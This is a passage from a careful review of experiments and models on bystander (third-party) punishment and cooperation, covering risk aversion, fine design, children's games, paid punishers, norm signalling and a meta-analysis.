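### Whether rare fines can sustain cooperation

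If offenders dislike risk strongly enough, bystanders might not need to punish often. *Rare Third-Party Punishment Promotes Cooperation in Risk-Averse Social Learning Dynamics* (Nakamura, 2019) explores this with an evolutionary model. Players meet in random pairs. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a player who defects on a cooperator earns 2 (in the main examples), and everyone else earns 0. An outside authority watches each game with probability *p* and fines defectors an amount *f*. Players copy the strategies they value more highly, so those strategies become more common.

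Players value a strategy with uncertain earnings *R* at

(1/*β*) × log(average of *e*^(*βR*)),

which is roughly the average of *R* plus *β*/2 times its variance. A negative *β* means that players dislike variable earnings, and a positive *β* means that they like them. When everyone cooperates, defectors cannot spread if

*p* > (1 − *e*^(−*βg*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*βf*)).

As *β* approaches zero, this becomes the risk-neutral condition, *p* > *g*/*f*. With a gain of 1, the formula gives these break-even probabilities:

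| Fine | Risk-averse (*β* = −1) | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking (*β* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 20% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.008% | 10% | 63% |

As the fine grows, the probability needed to deter risk-averse players falls very quickly, but for risk-seeking players it never drops below 63%.

But a *β* of −1 means an extreme dislike of risk. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss in which she could lose 1 unit, no matter how much she could win. With a *β* of −0.1, a fine of 3 needs a probability of 30% to deter her, only slightly below the 33% needed if she were risk-neutral. Most people probably have little reason to be so cautious about small sums, so the model fits serious penalties better than minor fines.

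An authority that watches too rarely to prevent all defection can still limit it. With a fine of 1 and a 15% chance of being watched, cooperators make up 15% of a risk-neutral population and about 57% of a risk-averse one with a *β* of −1. This works only if the authority also punishes when both players defect. If it fines only those who defect against a cooperator, defectors take over the whole population.

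Nakamura then replaced the authority with third parties who evolve along with everyone else and pay 1 to impose a fine of 3. Risk-neutral populations end up with many defectors. In risk-averse ones, many cooperators and a few punishers keep cooperation high. Players in this version also switch strategy at random 1% of the time, which keeps a few punishers in the population.

Here too, cooperation is harder to sustain if third parties ignore mutual defection. A very risk-averse player judges a strategy mainly by its worst outcome. If third parties punish all defectors, the worst outcome of defecting is to gain nothing and lose 3 units. If they punish only those who exploit a cooperator, anyone fined has also gained 2 units, so the worst outcome is a net loss of 1. Third parties in Zurich were lenient towards mutual defection, which is the policy that works worst in this model.

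Nakamura cites Qin and Wang's result as a sign that people are risk-averse. Risk aversion can explain why a 50% chance of a moderate fine worked better than a small, certain one. But risk aversion also implies that a 10% chance of a severe fine should have worked best, which it did not. Players may have ignored a fine that was rarely imposed. The model also assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, though Nakamura acknowledges that risk-takers may be more likely to break norms.

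### Strict and graduated fines

A punisher can fine every offender the same amount or in proportion to the offence. Suppose third parties in Zurich had taken 42 points from every dictator who gave less than half. A dictator who gave 40 would have gained 10 points and lost 42, so the fine would have deterred him. One who gave nothing would have gained 50 and lost 42, a net profit of 8 points. A flat fine can prevent small offences, but it gives anyone who offends a reason to commit a large offence instead of a small one. The proportional fines that third parties actually imposed took away most, but not all, of the profit at every level.

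Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, compared strict and graduated punishment in a simulation of 2,500 players. The players contributed to public goods in groups of four and punished members of their own group, so this was peer punishment. A strict punisher imposed the full fine on anyone who contributed less than a threshold and almost nothing on anyone above it. A graduated punisher reduced the fine steadily as the contribution rose. Players with low earnings were more likely to die, and the offspring of randomly chosen survivors replaced those who died.

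When players always met the same neighbours, strict fines led to more cooperation than graduated ones. A player just below the threshold for punishment paid as much as one who gave nothing, so neighbours' contributions and the thresholds rose together. When players met strangers in each round, graduated fines worked better. Strangers' contributions vary widely, so a strict punisher often spends the maximum to fine people she may never meet again. A graduated punisher spends less to fine those who contributed nearly enough.

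Fines that hardly depended on how much a player had contributed failed to deter in both settings, as we would expect if deterrence depends only on how much more low contributors are fined than high contributors.

Shimao and Nakamaru suggest that strict punishment suits small, stable communities and graduated punishment suits more fluid ones. But Elinor Ostrom found graduated penalties in long-lasting communities that share a resource such as a fishery or pasture, where people usually know one another. Their simulation also leaves out antisocial punishment and assumes that each unit spent on punishment takes 10 from the target, instead of the usual 3. This matters because cooperation among strangers depends on highly effective punishment.

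## Cooperation with and without a punishing bystander

A third party added to a game watches the players and may fine them. To separate the effects of being watched and being punishable, researchers need to assign people at random to three versions of the same game: one with no third party, one with a third party who only watches, and one with a third party who can also punish. Suppose 30% of players cooperate with no third party, 40% with an onlooker and 55% with a punisher. Being watched accounts for 10 percentage points of the increase, and the power to punish accounts for 15. An experiment without the watch-only version can only measure the two effects together.

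Fehr and Fischbacher ran only the version with punishment, because their question was whether third parties punish at all. Their dictators gave an average of 24.5 of their 100 points. In dictator games without punishment, people usually give around 20%, according to a review by the economist Colin Camerer. The third party therefore probably had little effect on how much dictators gave, which fits the earlier calculation that giving nothing remained slightly profitable after fines. But the two figures come from different people in different laboratories, so the comparison is weak evidence.

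The effect of being watched is hard to predict. Matthias Sutter and two colleagues found that a third party who could only observe raised cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, as Hou, Wang and colleagues (2018) report in *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?* But Martin Dufwenberg and Astri Muren found in 2006 that dictators gave less in front of an audience. The controlled experiments described below compare a punishing third party with no third party, so being watched could explain part of any difference between the two conditions.

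### Little effect on dictators

In *Third-party Punishment is more effective on Women*, Brañas-Garza and Ottone ran the dictator game with and without a third party at a university in Milan, with 35 dictators in each condition. Each dictator had 20 tokens and could give up to 5 to a recipient who had 10, so a gift of 5 made them equal. The third party also had 20 tokens and could spend 1 to take 2 from the dictator.

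Dictators gave an average of 0.94 tokens without a third party and 1.17 with one. The difference is about 0.17 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. Only one dictator in each condition gave 5 tokens. With so few dictators, the true effect could range from a fall of about 0.4 tokens to a rise of about 0.9, which would nearly double the average gift. The experiment therefore rules out a general move to equal sharing, but it could have missed a worthwhile increase in giving.

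The paper's title refers to a comparison by sex. Women gave 0.66 tokens without a third party and 1.63 with one, while men gave slightly less with a third party than without. But only 12 women were dictators in the game without a third party. The paper is also inconsistent about the dictators' sex. According to the text, women made up 66% of participants in the game without a third party and 46% in the game with one, but the table of gifts lists those as the percentages of dictators who were men. If the table's labels are reversed, men rather than women gave more when there was a third party than when there wasn't.

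Other dictator games provide no stronger evidence that bystanders restrain selfishness. The Fijian villagers described earlier gave less with a third party present than without one, and unpaid punishers had no clear effect in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*.

Gary Charness and two colleagues had more success with an investment game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who then decides how much to return. According to Hou and colleagues, players sent and returned a larger share when a third party could punish. Investors may have sent more because they expected the threat of punishment to make their partners return a fair share. A dictator doesn't depend on a partner to return money, so the threat can influence him only if he minds the fine or the third party's disapproval.

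### Expected fines and expected cooperation

In the largest controlled experiment on bystanders, reported in *Third party punishment increases cooperation in children* (2014), Lergetporer, Angerer and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of expectation. They tested 1,120 children aged 7 to 11 in the Italian city of Meran. Two children from different schools each received 2 tokens, which they could keep or pass to the other, and the experimenters doubled whatever they passed. Each child ended with 4 tokens if both passed and 2 if both kept. If only one passed, that child ended with none and the other had 6.

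Of these children, 554 played without a third party and 566 with one. Each child in the second group had his own third party, another child who had one token and could give it up to wipe out the player's earnings if the player defected. The third party could not punish cooperation.

| | No third party | Third party who can punish |
|---|---|---|
| Children who cooperated | 25% | 58% |
| Children who expected their partner to cooperate | 51% | 64% |
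| Children who expected punishment for defecting | – | 51% |
| Third parties who chose to punish defecting | – | 8% |

In *The roots of cooperation*, Bašić, Bindra and colleagues (2024) report that the threat of third-party punishment raised children's cooperation by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. The effect did not vary noticeably with age. When the children who had faced a third party played again without one, only 20% cooperated, so the effect did not last. *Third-Party Punishment or Compensation?* describes a similar result from a public goods game by Laetitia Mulder and colleagues, in which cooperation rose when third-party punishment was available and fell after it was removed.

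The children in Meran greatly overestimated the risk of punishment. If *c* is the chance that the partner cooperates and *q* the chance that the third party punishes defection, a child can expect to earn

4*c* by cooperating, and (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*c*) by defecting.

If *c* is 64%, as the children expected, cooperating has a higher expected payoff than defecting when *q* is above 44%. The children put *q* at 51%, so on average cooperating was the better choice given their beliefs. But given what the other children actually did, a child could expect about 2.3 tokens from cooperating and 4.0 from defecting.

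They were also more optimistic about their partners, and here they were roughly right, since 64% expected cooperation and 58% cooperated. Such optimism encourages conditional cooperation. Even in the game without a third party, where nobody could be fined, children who expected their partner to cooperate were 32 percentage points more likely to cooperate themselves.

Among the children who faced a third party, expecting cooperation raised the likelihood of cooperating by 42 percentage points and expecting punishment raised it by 38. Lergetporer and colleagues conclude that the two beliefs mattered about equally. But the third party increased expected punishment from zero to 51%, while expected cooperation rose by only 13 points. Given the effects above, the change in expected punishment would add about 19 points to the cooperation rate and the change in expected cooperation about 5. On this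 rough estimate, fear of a fine explains most of the 33-point increase in cooperation.

Even this estimate assumes that the beliefs caused the choices. The children stated their beliefs only after choosing, so a child who had just cooperated may have assumed that others would too. They earned a token for each correct guess, which gave them a reason to answer honestly but would not correct a sincere mistake.

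Lergetporer and colleagues suggest that exaggerated fear of punishment may explain why field researchers see so much cooperation and so little punishment by third parties. But these children played the game once and learned the result three months later, when they collected their sweets and toys. People who regularly see cheats go unpunished have many chances to learn that their fear is exaggerated.

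### Punishment and reciprocity in younger children

Bašić and colleagues had 929 children aged 3 to 6 in Austrian kindergartens play a repeated game. In each of five rounds, a child either kept 1 token or gave 2 to a partner. They compared punishment with two other ways of encouraging cooperation, direct reciprocity, in which people treat a partner according to how he has treated them, and indirect reciprocity, in which they go by how he has treated others.

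| Condition | Partner | Children who cooperated | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | New each round, past behaviour unknown | 29% | – |
| Direct reciprocity | Same for all five rounds | 28% | −0.06 |
| Indirect reciprocity | New each round, past behaviour known | 24% | −0.19 |
| Third-party punishment | New each round, past behaviour unknown | 68% | 0.99 |

Reciprocity failed even though the children were more likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated more often. Fewer than a quarter cooperated in the first round of either reciprocity condition, so the behaviour they had to reciprocate was mostly defection.

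With a third party present, 64% of children cooperated in the first round. Bašić and colleagues attribute this to the children expecting punishment, because no third party had yet punished anyone in the real game. But the children had already played four practice rounds, and in two of them a cartoon monkey punished defection. This gave them good reason to take the threat seriously, and children who only hear the rules might not do so.

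The threat was also real, since 55% of third parties in this experiment chose to punish, compared with 8% of the older children in Meran. The reason for the gap is unclear, although a token could punish both players here if both had defected. After defecting, children who lost their tokens cooperated in the next round 61% of the time, compared with 35% for those who went unpunished. Since the researchers matched third parties to pairs at random, this is good evidence that being punished changed behaviour.

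The effect of a third party grew with age and with scores on a reasoning test, so some of the youngest children may not have fully understood the threat. As in Meran, third parties could punish only defection, so both experiments show what bystanders can achieve when they cannot fine cooperators. In Zurich and Newcastle, third parties were able to fine cooperators and sometimes did.

### Punishment and reward

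Hou and colleagues compared punishment with reward among 280 students at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University in China. Groups of four played ten rounds of the standard public goods game, and each player received 20 tokens per round. Ten groups were assigned to each of four conditions. In three of the conditions, each group had four third parties who saw what each player had contributed, and the experimenters carried out the decisions of one of them, chosen at random. At the usual rate, each token a third party spent on a fine or reward took three tokens from a player or gave a player three.

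A player gains 0.6 tokens by keeping one more token instead of contributing it. The last two columns of the table show how much of this gain the third parties' sanctions offset. These figures come from the researchers' estimates of how sanctions varied with contributions.

| Third parties could | Average contribution | Loss for each token below the others' average | Gain for each token above the others' average |
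|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (no third party) | 7.7 | – | – |
| Reward | 10.3 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Punish | 12.4 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Punish and reward | 14.4 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Punishment clearly raised contributions, by about 1.5 standard deviations. This looks much larger than the effects in children, but the figure compares averages of whole groups, which vary less than individuals do. Contributions held up over the ten rounds with punishment but declined with reward. Reward alone did not reliably raise contributions, though ten groups per condition may have been too few to detect a moderate effect. The differences between punishment and reward, and between punishment alone and both together, could be due to chance.

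The last two columns help explain how people behaved. Under punishment, giving less than the others no longer paid, but giving more was still costly, so players had a reason to stay close to the average. Under reward, a generous player got his extra tokens back and a free rider kept most of his profit. Contributions were indeed more spread out under reward than under punishment. Even with punishment, the lowest contributor in a group usually still ended up with the most money, because fines did little to help those who gave more than their share.

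Combining punishment and reward made up for some of the weaknesses of each, but this may not hold in other games. In the investment game by Charness and colleagues, players were less generous when third parties could both punish and reward than when they could only punish.

### Whether the group ends up richer

In Meran, every child who passed on their 2 tokens added 2 to the pair's total earnings. With 25% cooperating, the average child earned 2.49 tokens. With 58% cooperating, the average was 3.16, before subtracting the tokens that defectors lost and those that third parties spent. A defector could lose an average of 4.32 tokens. The last column shows what would have happened if third parties had punished as often as the children expected, with cooperation unchanged.

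| Tokens per player | No third party | 8% of defectors punished | 51% of defectors punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings before fines | 2.49 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Lost to fines | 0 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Spent by third parties | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| What remains | 2.49 | 2.98 | 2.02 |

The third parties thus left the children about 20% better off overall, but only because they punished so rarely. A group gains most when people expect punishment but third parties seldom carry it out. If they had punished as often as the children expected, everyone together would have had less than with no third party. The break-even punishment rate is about 30%.

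The Austrian results are less favourable, because third parties there did carry out the threat. Without a third party, the average child earned about 1.29 tokens a round. With one, the average child earned 1.68 before fines, but fines took about 0.42 and third parties spent about 0.15 per player, which left 1.1. This calculation assumes that third parties punished at the same rate in every round and that the two children in a pair chose independently. Cooperation more than doubled, but the children and third parties together ended up slightly poorer. They would have broken even if cooperation had reached about 75%. It was still rising slowly, so it might have reached that level in a longer game.

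Fines wasted so much in both experiments partly because a single token destroyed everything a defector had earned. A smaller fine would have wasted less, but it might also have deterred fewer children.

### When punishment by peers pays

No experiment on bystanders has varied the rules widely enough to show when punishment leaves a group better off. The best evidence comes from a study of peer punishment by Alsobay and colleagues, in which the effect of punishment on efficiency ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss depending on the rules.

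The rules probably matter less than the most extreme results suggest. The researchers ran each of the first 320 sets of rules only once, then grouped similar sets to estimate the effects. They estimated that only about a third of the variation between groups reflected real differences and the rest was noise. They then tested 20 new pairs of rule sets, with 8 to 12 games under each set. Punishment still raised efficiency in some pairs and lowered it in others, from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best case and from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst. The average loss was smaller this time, from 0.72 to 0.68, and could be due to chance.

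Alsobay and colleagues built a statistical model from the first set of games and tested it on the new settings. It explained about half of the variation in how efficient groups with punishment were. They also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions. Neither the academics' average forecast nor the public's was much better than assuming the same result every time, and no individual forecaster beat the model.

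To find out which rules mattered, the researchers scrambled one rule at a time in the data and measured how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling whether players could talk increased the error by 60%. The next most important rule was whether players' money started in their own accounts or in the common fund, and scrambling it increased the error by 18%. Longer games made punishment more worthwhile only if players could talk, and less so if they could see one another's earnings. Punishment also worked better when players could reward each other.

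The predictions hardly changed with how much a fine cost the punisher or how much it took from the person fined. This is surprising given the calculations in the previous section, but those assumed that punishers' behaviour stayed the same. People may spend less on punishment when each fine does more damage, which would leave the total damage much the same. The researchers also acknowledge that the model may have missed an effect.

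Fines and fees destroy money whoever imposes them, so cooperation and earnings can also diverge when bystanders punish, as they seem to have done in Austria. Revenge is less likely to carry over to bystander punishment. Players who can see everyone's earnings may work out who fined them and fine that person in return, but the players in Hou's experiment could not punish a third party.

Talking could also help when a bystander can punish, if it lets players agree on what each should contribute and so leaves less to punish. It might do less to coordinate the fines, since an outsider may not hear what the group agreed. The children in Meran and Austria and the students in China all played without being able to talk to one another, so their results cannot show which effect matters more.

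## Punishment as a signal of the norm

People can learn what others expect of them from a fine as well as from conversation. A newcomer fined for leaving rubbish beside the bins learns what the offence costs. He also learns that his neighbours object to it, which he may not have known or had in mind.

If punishment works purely by deterrence, people keep a rule only when breaking it would raise their expected fine by more than they gain. The rival explanation is that punishment works largely by bringing a social norm to mind, an effect psychologists call norm activation. In this account, punishment signals what everyone ought to do, not the punisher's own character.

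Researchers can separate punishment's deterrent effect from its effect as a signal of the norm by keeping the fine the same and changing the punisher's motive. Suppose a traffic warden moves from a fixed salary to a commission but keeps writing the same tickets. A driver who cares only about money should park as he did before, but one who took tickets as a sign of disapproval may take them less seriously, because the commission now offers another explanation for them. If the commission leads her to write more tickets, deterrence should improve parking, as long as she doesn't also ticket people who parked legally.

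An experiment in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* (Xiao, 2013) supports the signal explanation. When people knew that enforcers could profit from punishing, they stopped seeing punishment as a sign that someone had broken a norm, and it influenced their behaviour much less.

### Paying the punisher

In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Raihan Alam and Tage Rai tested how paying punishers affects sharing. In their first experiment, 950 people in the United States played a dictator game once. Each had 20 dollars and could either keep it all or give half to a recipient. Some played without a third party. The rest faced a third party who could take 5 or 10 dollars from them, depending on the condition, whether or not they shared. Half of these dictators also knew that the third party would receive a bonus for punishing, but not how large it was.

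About 58% of dictators shared when there was no third party and 59% when there was an unpaid one, but only 49% shared when the third party was paid. The size of the fine made no measurable difference. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because a dictator gained 10 dollars by keeping everything. A fine of 5 dollars could not cancel that gain, and a fine of 10 dollars could do so only if it was certain. It is harder to explain why dictators shared less when the third party was paid, since payment should make punishment more likely.

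It did so in the second experiment, in which 668 people played 12 rounds as dictators, recipients or third parties. Dictators played four rounds without a third party, then four with paid third parties and four with unpaid ones, in either order. Paid third parties received 5 cents each time they punished. The table shows how often they punished and what a dictator could expect to keep if the fine was 10 dollars.

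| Third party | Fined dictators who kept everything | Fined dictators who shared | Dictator's expected earnings from keeping | Dictator's expected earnings from sharing | Gain from keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 51% | 8% | $14.90 | $9.20 | $5.70 |
| Paid | 72% | 23% | $12.80 | $7.70 | $5.10 |

Keeping everything instead of sharing raised a dictator's risk of a fine by 43 percentage points with an unpaid third party and by 49 with a paid one. With a $5 fine, the expected gain from keeping was $7.85 with an unpaid punisher and $7.55 with a paid one. The incentive to share was slightly stronger with paid punishers, although the difference could be due to chance. Yet sharing fell when paid punishers were introduced, while with unpaid ones it stayed close to its level in the last round without a third party. The fall began in the first round with paid punishers, before they had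 fined anyone, so dictators were not simply reacting to unfair fines they had already paid.

*Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* reports that a bonus for punishing nearly halved people's willingness to punish unfair offers, though large enough payments restored it. It is unclear why a bonus of only 5 cents increased punishment here.

Most people do not foresee that paid punishers will reduce sharing. Alam and Rai let 399 recipients choose the kind of third party their dictator would face, and told them to maximize their earnings. About 43% chose a paid punisher, 25% an unpaid one and 33% none. Most of those who chose a paid punisher also chose the $10 fine. Based on the first experiment, they could expect to earn $4.73, compared with $5.84 with no third party. In a separate survey of 286 people, 89% expected a bonus to increase punishment, 85% expected a third party to increase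 sharing, and 63% thought recipients would earn more if the punisher was paid.

### Fear of an unfair fine

Alam and Rai argue that paying punishers obscures their motive, so dictators can no longer tell from the threat of a fine that they ought to share. A simpler explanation is that dictators expected a paid punisher to fine them whatever they did. Deterrence would still explain their behavior, because they would be responding to the fines they expected.

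Small errors in those expectations would be enough. Suppose dictators correctly guessed every figure in the table except the 23% risk of being fined for sharing when the punisher was paid. If they put that risk above 29%, they would see less financial reason to share than when the punisher was unpaid, and at 72% they would see none.

Fear of an unfair fine could explain why fewer people shared with a paid punisher than with none. A dictator who expects a 10-dollar fine whether or not he shares would end up with nothing if he shared, while the recipient would have 10 dollars. Someone willing to split the money equally might refuse that outcome. This explanation predicts more sharing when the fine is 5 dollars, because the dictator would end up less far behind the recipient. But among dictators with paid punishers, sharing differed by only about 3 percentage points between the two fine sizes.

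Alam and Rai's third experiment was meant to test whether experience could undo the harm that paying punishers does to sharing. The 994 dictators played eight rounds and believed that a paid or unpaid person was deciding whether to fine them, but a computer took 10 dollars from everyone who kept the money and nothing from anyone who shared. Dictators therefore ended every round with 10 dollars whether or not they shared. Sharing increased with both kinds of punisher, but the gap in sharing between the paid and unpaid conditions did not narrow.

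This evidence that dictators were responding to more than the risk of a fine is weaker than it looks. A dictator who kept everything learned only that he had lost 10 dollars, which would also have happened if the punisher fined everybody. He could learn that sharing was safe only by sharing. A better test would show every dictator what happened to those who shared.

In a fourth experiment, with 1,011 dictators, some learned that the third party could fine them only if they kept everything. This increased sharing with both kinds of punisher, but more so with paid ones, and largely reversed the drop in sharing that payment had caused. Both explanations predict this result, because the rule removes the risk of an unfair fine and also makes it obvious that sharing is expected.

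The best evidence for a change in norms comes from a survey of 403 people who imagined playing the game. When the punisher was paid, 72% thought the game was about maximising earnings rather than reaching a fair outcome, compared with 53% when the punisher was unpaid. Trust in the paid punisher was only slightly lower, and that difference could be due to chance. But these people had no money at stake. In another survey, people who imagined being dictators trusted a paid punisher less than those who imagined being recipients did, so distrust may matter more to people who could lose money. Alam and Rai acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effect of a changed norm from that of fearing unfair fines.

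### The same fine with a different motive

In *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022) removed that fear by ensuring that only the selfish choice could be fined and that the size of the fine was known in advance. They put 883 people in the United Kingdom into groups of three. One player chose between a communal project, which paid each player 8 pounds, and an exclusive project, which paid the chooser and one other player 12 pounds each but the third only 6.

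Before the chooser decided, another player could attach a fee to the exclusive project, which would cost each of the two people who gained from the project 2 pounds. The chooser would then earn 10 pounds from it instead of 12, still more than the 8 he would earn by cooperating. In one condition, the exclusive project harmed the player who could set the fee, so she could use the fee to protect her own earnings. In the other, she would gain from the project, so the fee would cost her money and could benefit only the third player. The chooser faced the same payoffs in both conditions and said what he would do with and without the fee.

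| Person harmed by the selfish choice | Cooperated without a fee | Cooperated with a fee | Cooperated only without a fee | Cooperated only with a fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player who set the fee | 47.2% | 47.9% | 13.4% | 14.1% |
| The third player | 38.5% | 55.4% | 4.1% | 20.9% |

The fee raised cooperation only when it protected someone other than the player who set it. When it protected that player, it led about as many people to stop cooperating as to start. If people deciding whether to cooperate cared only about their own money, the fee should have had the same effect in both conditions.

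Nosenzo and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A chooser cooperates if

*k* × *S* ≥ the money he gives up by cooperating,

where *S* is the stigma of choosing selfishly and *k* is how much he cares about it. He gives up 4 pounds without a fee and 2 with one. A fee can therefore make a person stop cooperating only if it cuts the stigma by more than half.

The researchers estimated the stigma, *S*, by asking people to rate how appropriate most others would find each choice, on a scale from 1 to 5, and taking the difference between the two ratings. A self-serving fee reduced *S* from 1.76 to 0.62, while a fee that protected the third player raised it from 1.11 to 1.41. With these averages, the model predicts that the smallest *k* at which someone cooperates rises from 2.3 to 3.2 with a self-serving fee and falls from 3.6 to 1.4 with an unselfish one. The model correctly predicts the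 effect of the unselfish fee, but it also predicts that a self-serving fee will reduce cooperation overall, which did not happen.

Resentment might explain part of the result. Choosing the exclusive project hurt the player who had set a self-serving fee, so anyone annoyed by the fee could retaliate while earning more money. But the ratings of these choices changed too, and people gave them before they knew their own role, when they had nobody to retaliate against. Unlike the self-serving fee, the unselfish fee cost the player who set it money, so choosers may have responded to her sacrifice as well as her motive. She was also not quite a bystander, since she would have profited from the offence.

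### A fine too small to matter

If punishment is a signal, even a trivial fine should have some effect. *Spillover Effects of Third-Party Punishment on Cooperation* (Chen, Xing and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 252 students in China, who played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, a player could keep 10 tokens or contribute them, and keeping them left the player 5 tokens better off.

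In the control condition, everyone who kept the tokens paid an outsider a tax of 1 token. In the other two conditions, the outsider could pay 5 tokens to fine anyone who kept the tokens. Students contributed in 36% of rounds with the tax, 48% with a possible fine of 1 token and 59% with a possible fine of 10.

A possible fine of 1 token cannot deter people more than a certain tax of 1 token, so the increase from 36% to 48% must have another cause. Chen and colleagues attribute it to norm activation. But players could have seen the tax as the price of keeping their money, and so thought keeping it was acceptable. Every player faced either a tax or a fine, so the tax may have lowered contributions rather than the fine raising them. The further increase with the larger fine suggests that money mattered too. Xiao and Houser's small fines, described earlier, worked only when the whole group, not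 just the offender, heard about them.

Signals that carry little material penalty may lose their force over time. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2024) reports a public goods game that lasted 40 rounds, far longer than usual. Some players could pay to reduce others' earnings, some could only send numerical ratings of disapproval, and some could do neither. Contributions rose steadily with costly punishment. With disapproval alone, they fell after the early rounds and ended no higher than in groups that could do neither. Sparks and colleagues had predicted that people would learn to ignore disapproval that led to no material loss. The punishers were fellow players, not bystanders, but a third party's token fine may well lose its force in the same way over more than ten rounds.

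### Effects on later games and on observers

A reminder of a norm could also affect people when nobody can punish them. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking 300 students to play five rounds as dictators, with a third party who could punish unfair gifts. The recipients and third parties were really computer programs. At least once, 179 of the students gave less than 30%. The researchers told a random half of these 179 that a third party had punished them, and told the rest nothing.

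Both groups then played new games after hearing that nobody could punish them.

| Measure | Told they had been punished | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gift in a dictator game (0 to 10 tokens) | 3.55 | 2.46 |
| Contribution to a public good (0 to 20 tokens) | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Estimate of what other dictators give | 3.80 | 2.83 |
| Gift they thought others would approve of | 5.62 | 4.10 |

The difference in the public goods game was only just statistically significant, so the evidence that the effect carries over to a different kind of game is weaker. Chen and colleagues calculate that the students' beliefs about what others do and approve of account for 77% of the effect on gifts. But people who intend to give more may also assume that others are generous, so their beliefs may partly result from that intention.

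To test the effect on observers, the researchers asked 160 students how much they would give as dictators, showed them one round of the game, and asked again. Among those who saw a dictator give 20% and receive a fine, the average rose from 2.30 to 4.54 tokens. Among those who saw an equal split and no fine, it barely changed, from 2.80 to 2.87. Nobody saw a selfish dictator go unpunished, so some of the effect may have come from seeing selfishness itself, which can also remind people of the norm. Students who saw the fine could also have guessed the desired answer fairly easily, because they were asked the same question before and after seeing it.

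If the students believed what they had heard, fear of punishment cannot explain either effect. But less than an hour passed between the stages, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the change lasts. *Gossip Versus Punishment* found no such carry-over from punishment. Groups that had been able to punish were no more trusting or trustworthy in a later investment game than groups that had not, but groups that had been able to gossip were more trusting and more trustworthy.

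### When the sanction is withdrawn

A fine may remind people what they should do, but it also gives them a reason to doubt that others would do it willingly. In three experiments in *Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder, van Daele and colleagues, 2006), people who had played under a sanctioning system trusted their group members less after it was removed than people who had never had one. Where trust was high to begin with, the sanction also reduced cooperation. If everyone cooperates while they could be fined, nobody can tell who would have cooperated anyway. *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005) suggests that sanctions can be hard to give up because having them makes people more pessimistic about managing without them.

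Introducing sanctions can also reduce cooperation. *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems* (van der Weele, 2007) models a government that knows better than its citizens how many of them are selfish. Some citizens will cooperate only if they expect others to. When the government introduces sanctions, these citizens may conclude that many others are selfish and stop cooperating, so the government may do better to keep sanctions low.

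Experimental results differ on how much this affects behaviour. Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found that cooperation fell after they removed a system of rewards and punishments, and that it lasted better when they had encouraged it with a moral appeal instead. Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) tested punishment alone, with 200 participants in Japan who played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. In half the groups, anyone who contributed too little in the first five rounds automatically lost 12 points.

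| Groups | Average contribution, rounds 1–5 (out of 20) | Average contribution, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines in rounds 1–5 only | 14.12 | 7.67 |
| No fines | 8.51 | 5.72 |

Contributions fell sharply once the fines stopped, but not below those of groups that had never had fines. The difference between the two sets of groups could be due to chance. The true effect likely lies between a trivial fall of 0.09 standard deviations and a rise of 0.78, so fines of this kind probably do little harm after they end. Cooperation almost always drops when punishment stops, as it did among the children in Meran, so a drop shows that the punishment did damage only if cooperation falls below the level of people who never faced punishment.

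Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions*, had no such comparison group, but they tested whether expectations about others contribute to the drop. In one experiment, 606 Americans played one round of a public goods game with a third party who could punish and then one without. Contributions fell less when the experimenters said they were removing the punishment because they trusted most people to contribute enough. Players who read this message also trusted one another more. The message also worked in another experiment, where the third party sent it. In an experiment with peer punishment, it kept contributions about as high as continued punishment did.

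The findings of Chen and colleagues and of Mulder and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Chen's students made a single decision in each new game, soon after learning of a fine. In Mizuno and Shimizu's experiment, groups that had faced fines also contributed more in the first round without them, about 10 points compared with just under 8, but the advantage faded over later rounds. A fine could therefore leave people with a stronger sense of what they ought to do but fail to sustain cooperation once they see others contributing less.

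Studies disagree about how punishment changes what people expect of others. Chen's punished students thought other dictators were more generous, whereas Mulder's participants trusted their group members less. One possible reason is that Chen's students learned only about their own punishment, and a person fined for giving too little may conclude that most people give more. Someone who has watched a whole group contribute under threat of a fine has reason to conclude that the threat made them do it. Nobody has tested this by asking the same people, after a fine, both how others will behave and why.

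## What the experiments show when pooled

Results from single experiments on bystanders range from almost no effect on dictators in Milan to more than a doubling of cooperation among children in Meran. A meta-analysis averages such results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *The effects of third-party intervention on prosocial behavior* (Shen, Cai and Wu, 2025) pools 130 estimates of the effects of third parties who could punish, reward or compensate. The estimates come from 40 articles with 10,289 participants. The articles were in Chinese or English and included theses and conference papers.

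Shen and colleagues included only experiments with a comparison group that had either no third party or one who could only watch. They left out results about victims and punishers. Their search ended in March 2025, so it missed the experiments by Alam and Rai, in which an unpaid punisher made almost no difference to sharing.

### The average effect

Such work usually measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Shen and colleagues found an average of 0.73, with a plausible range of 0.57 to 0.88. For punishment alone, the average was 0.80 (0.61 to 0.99).

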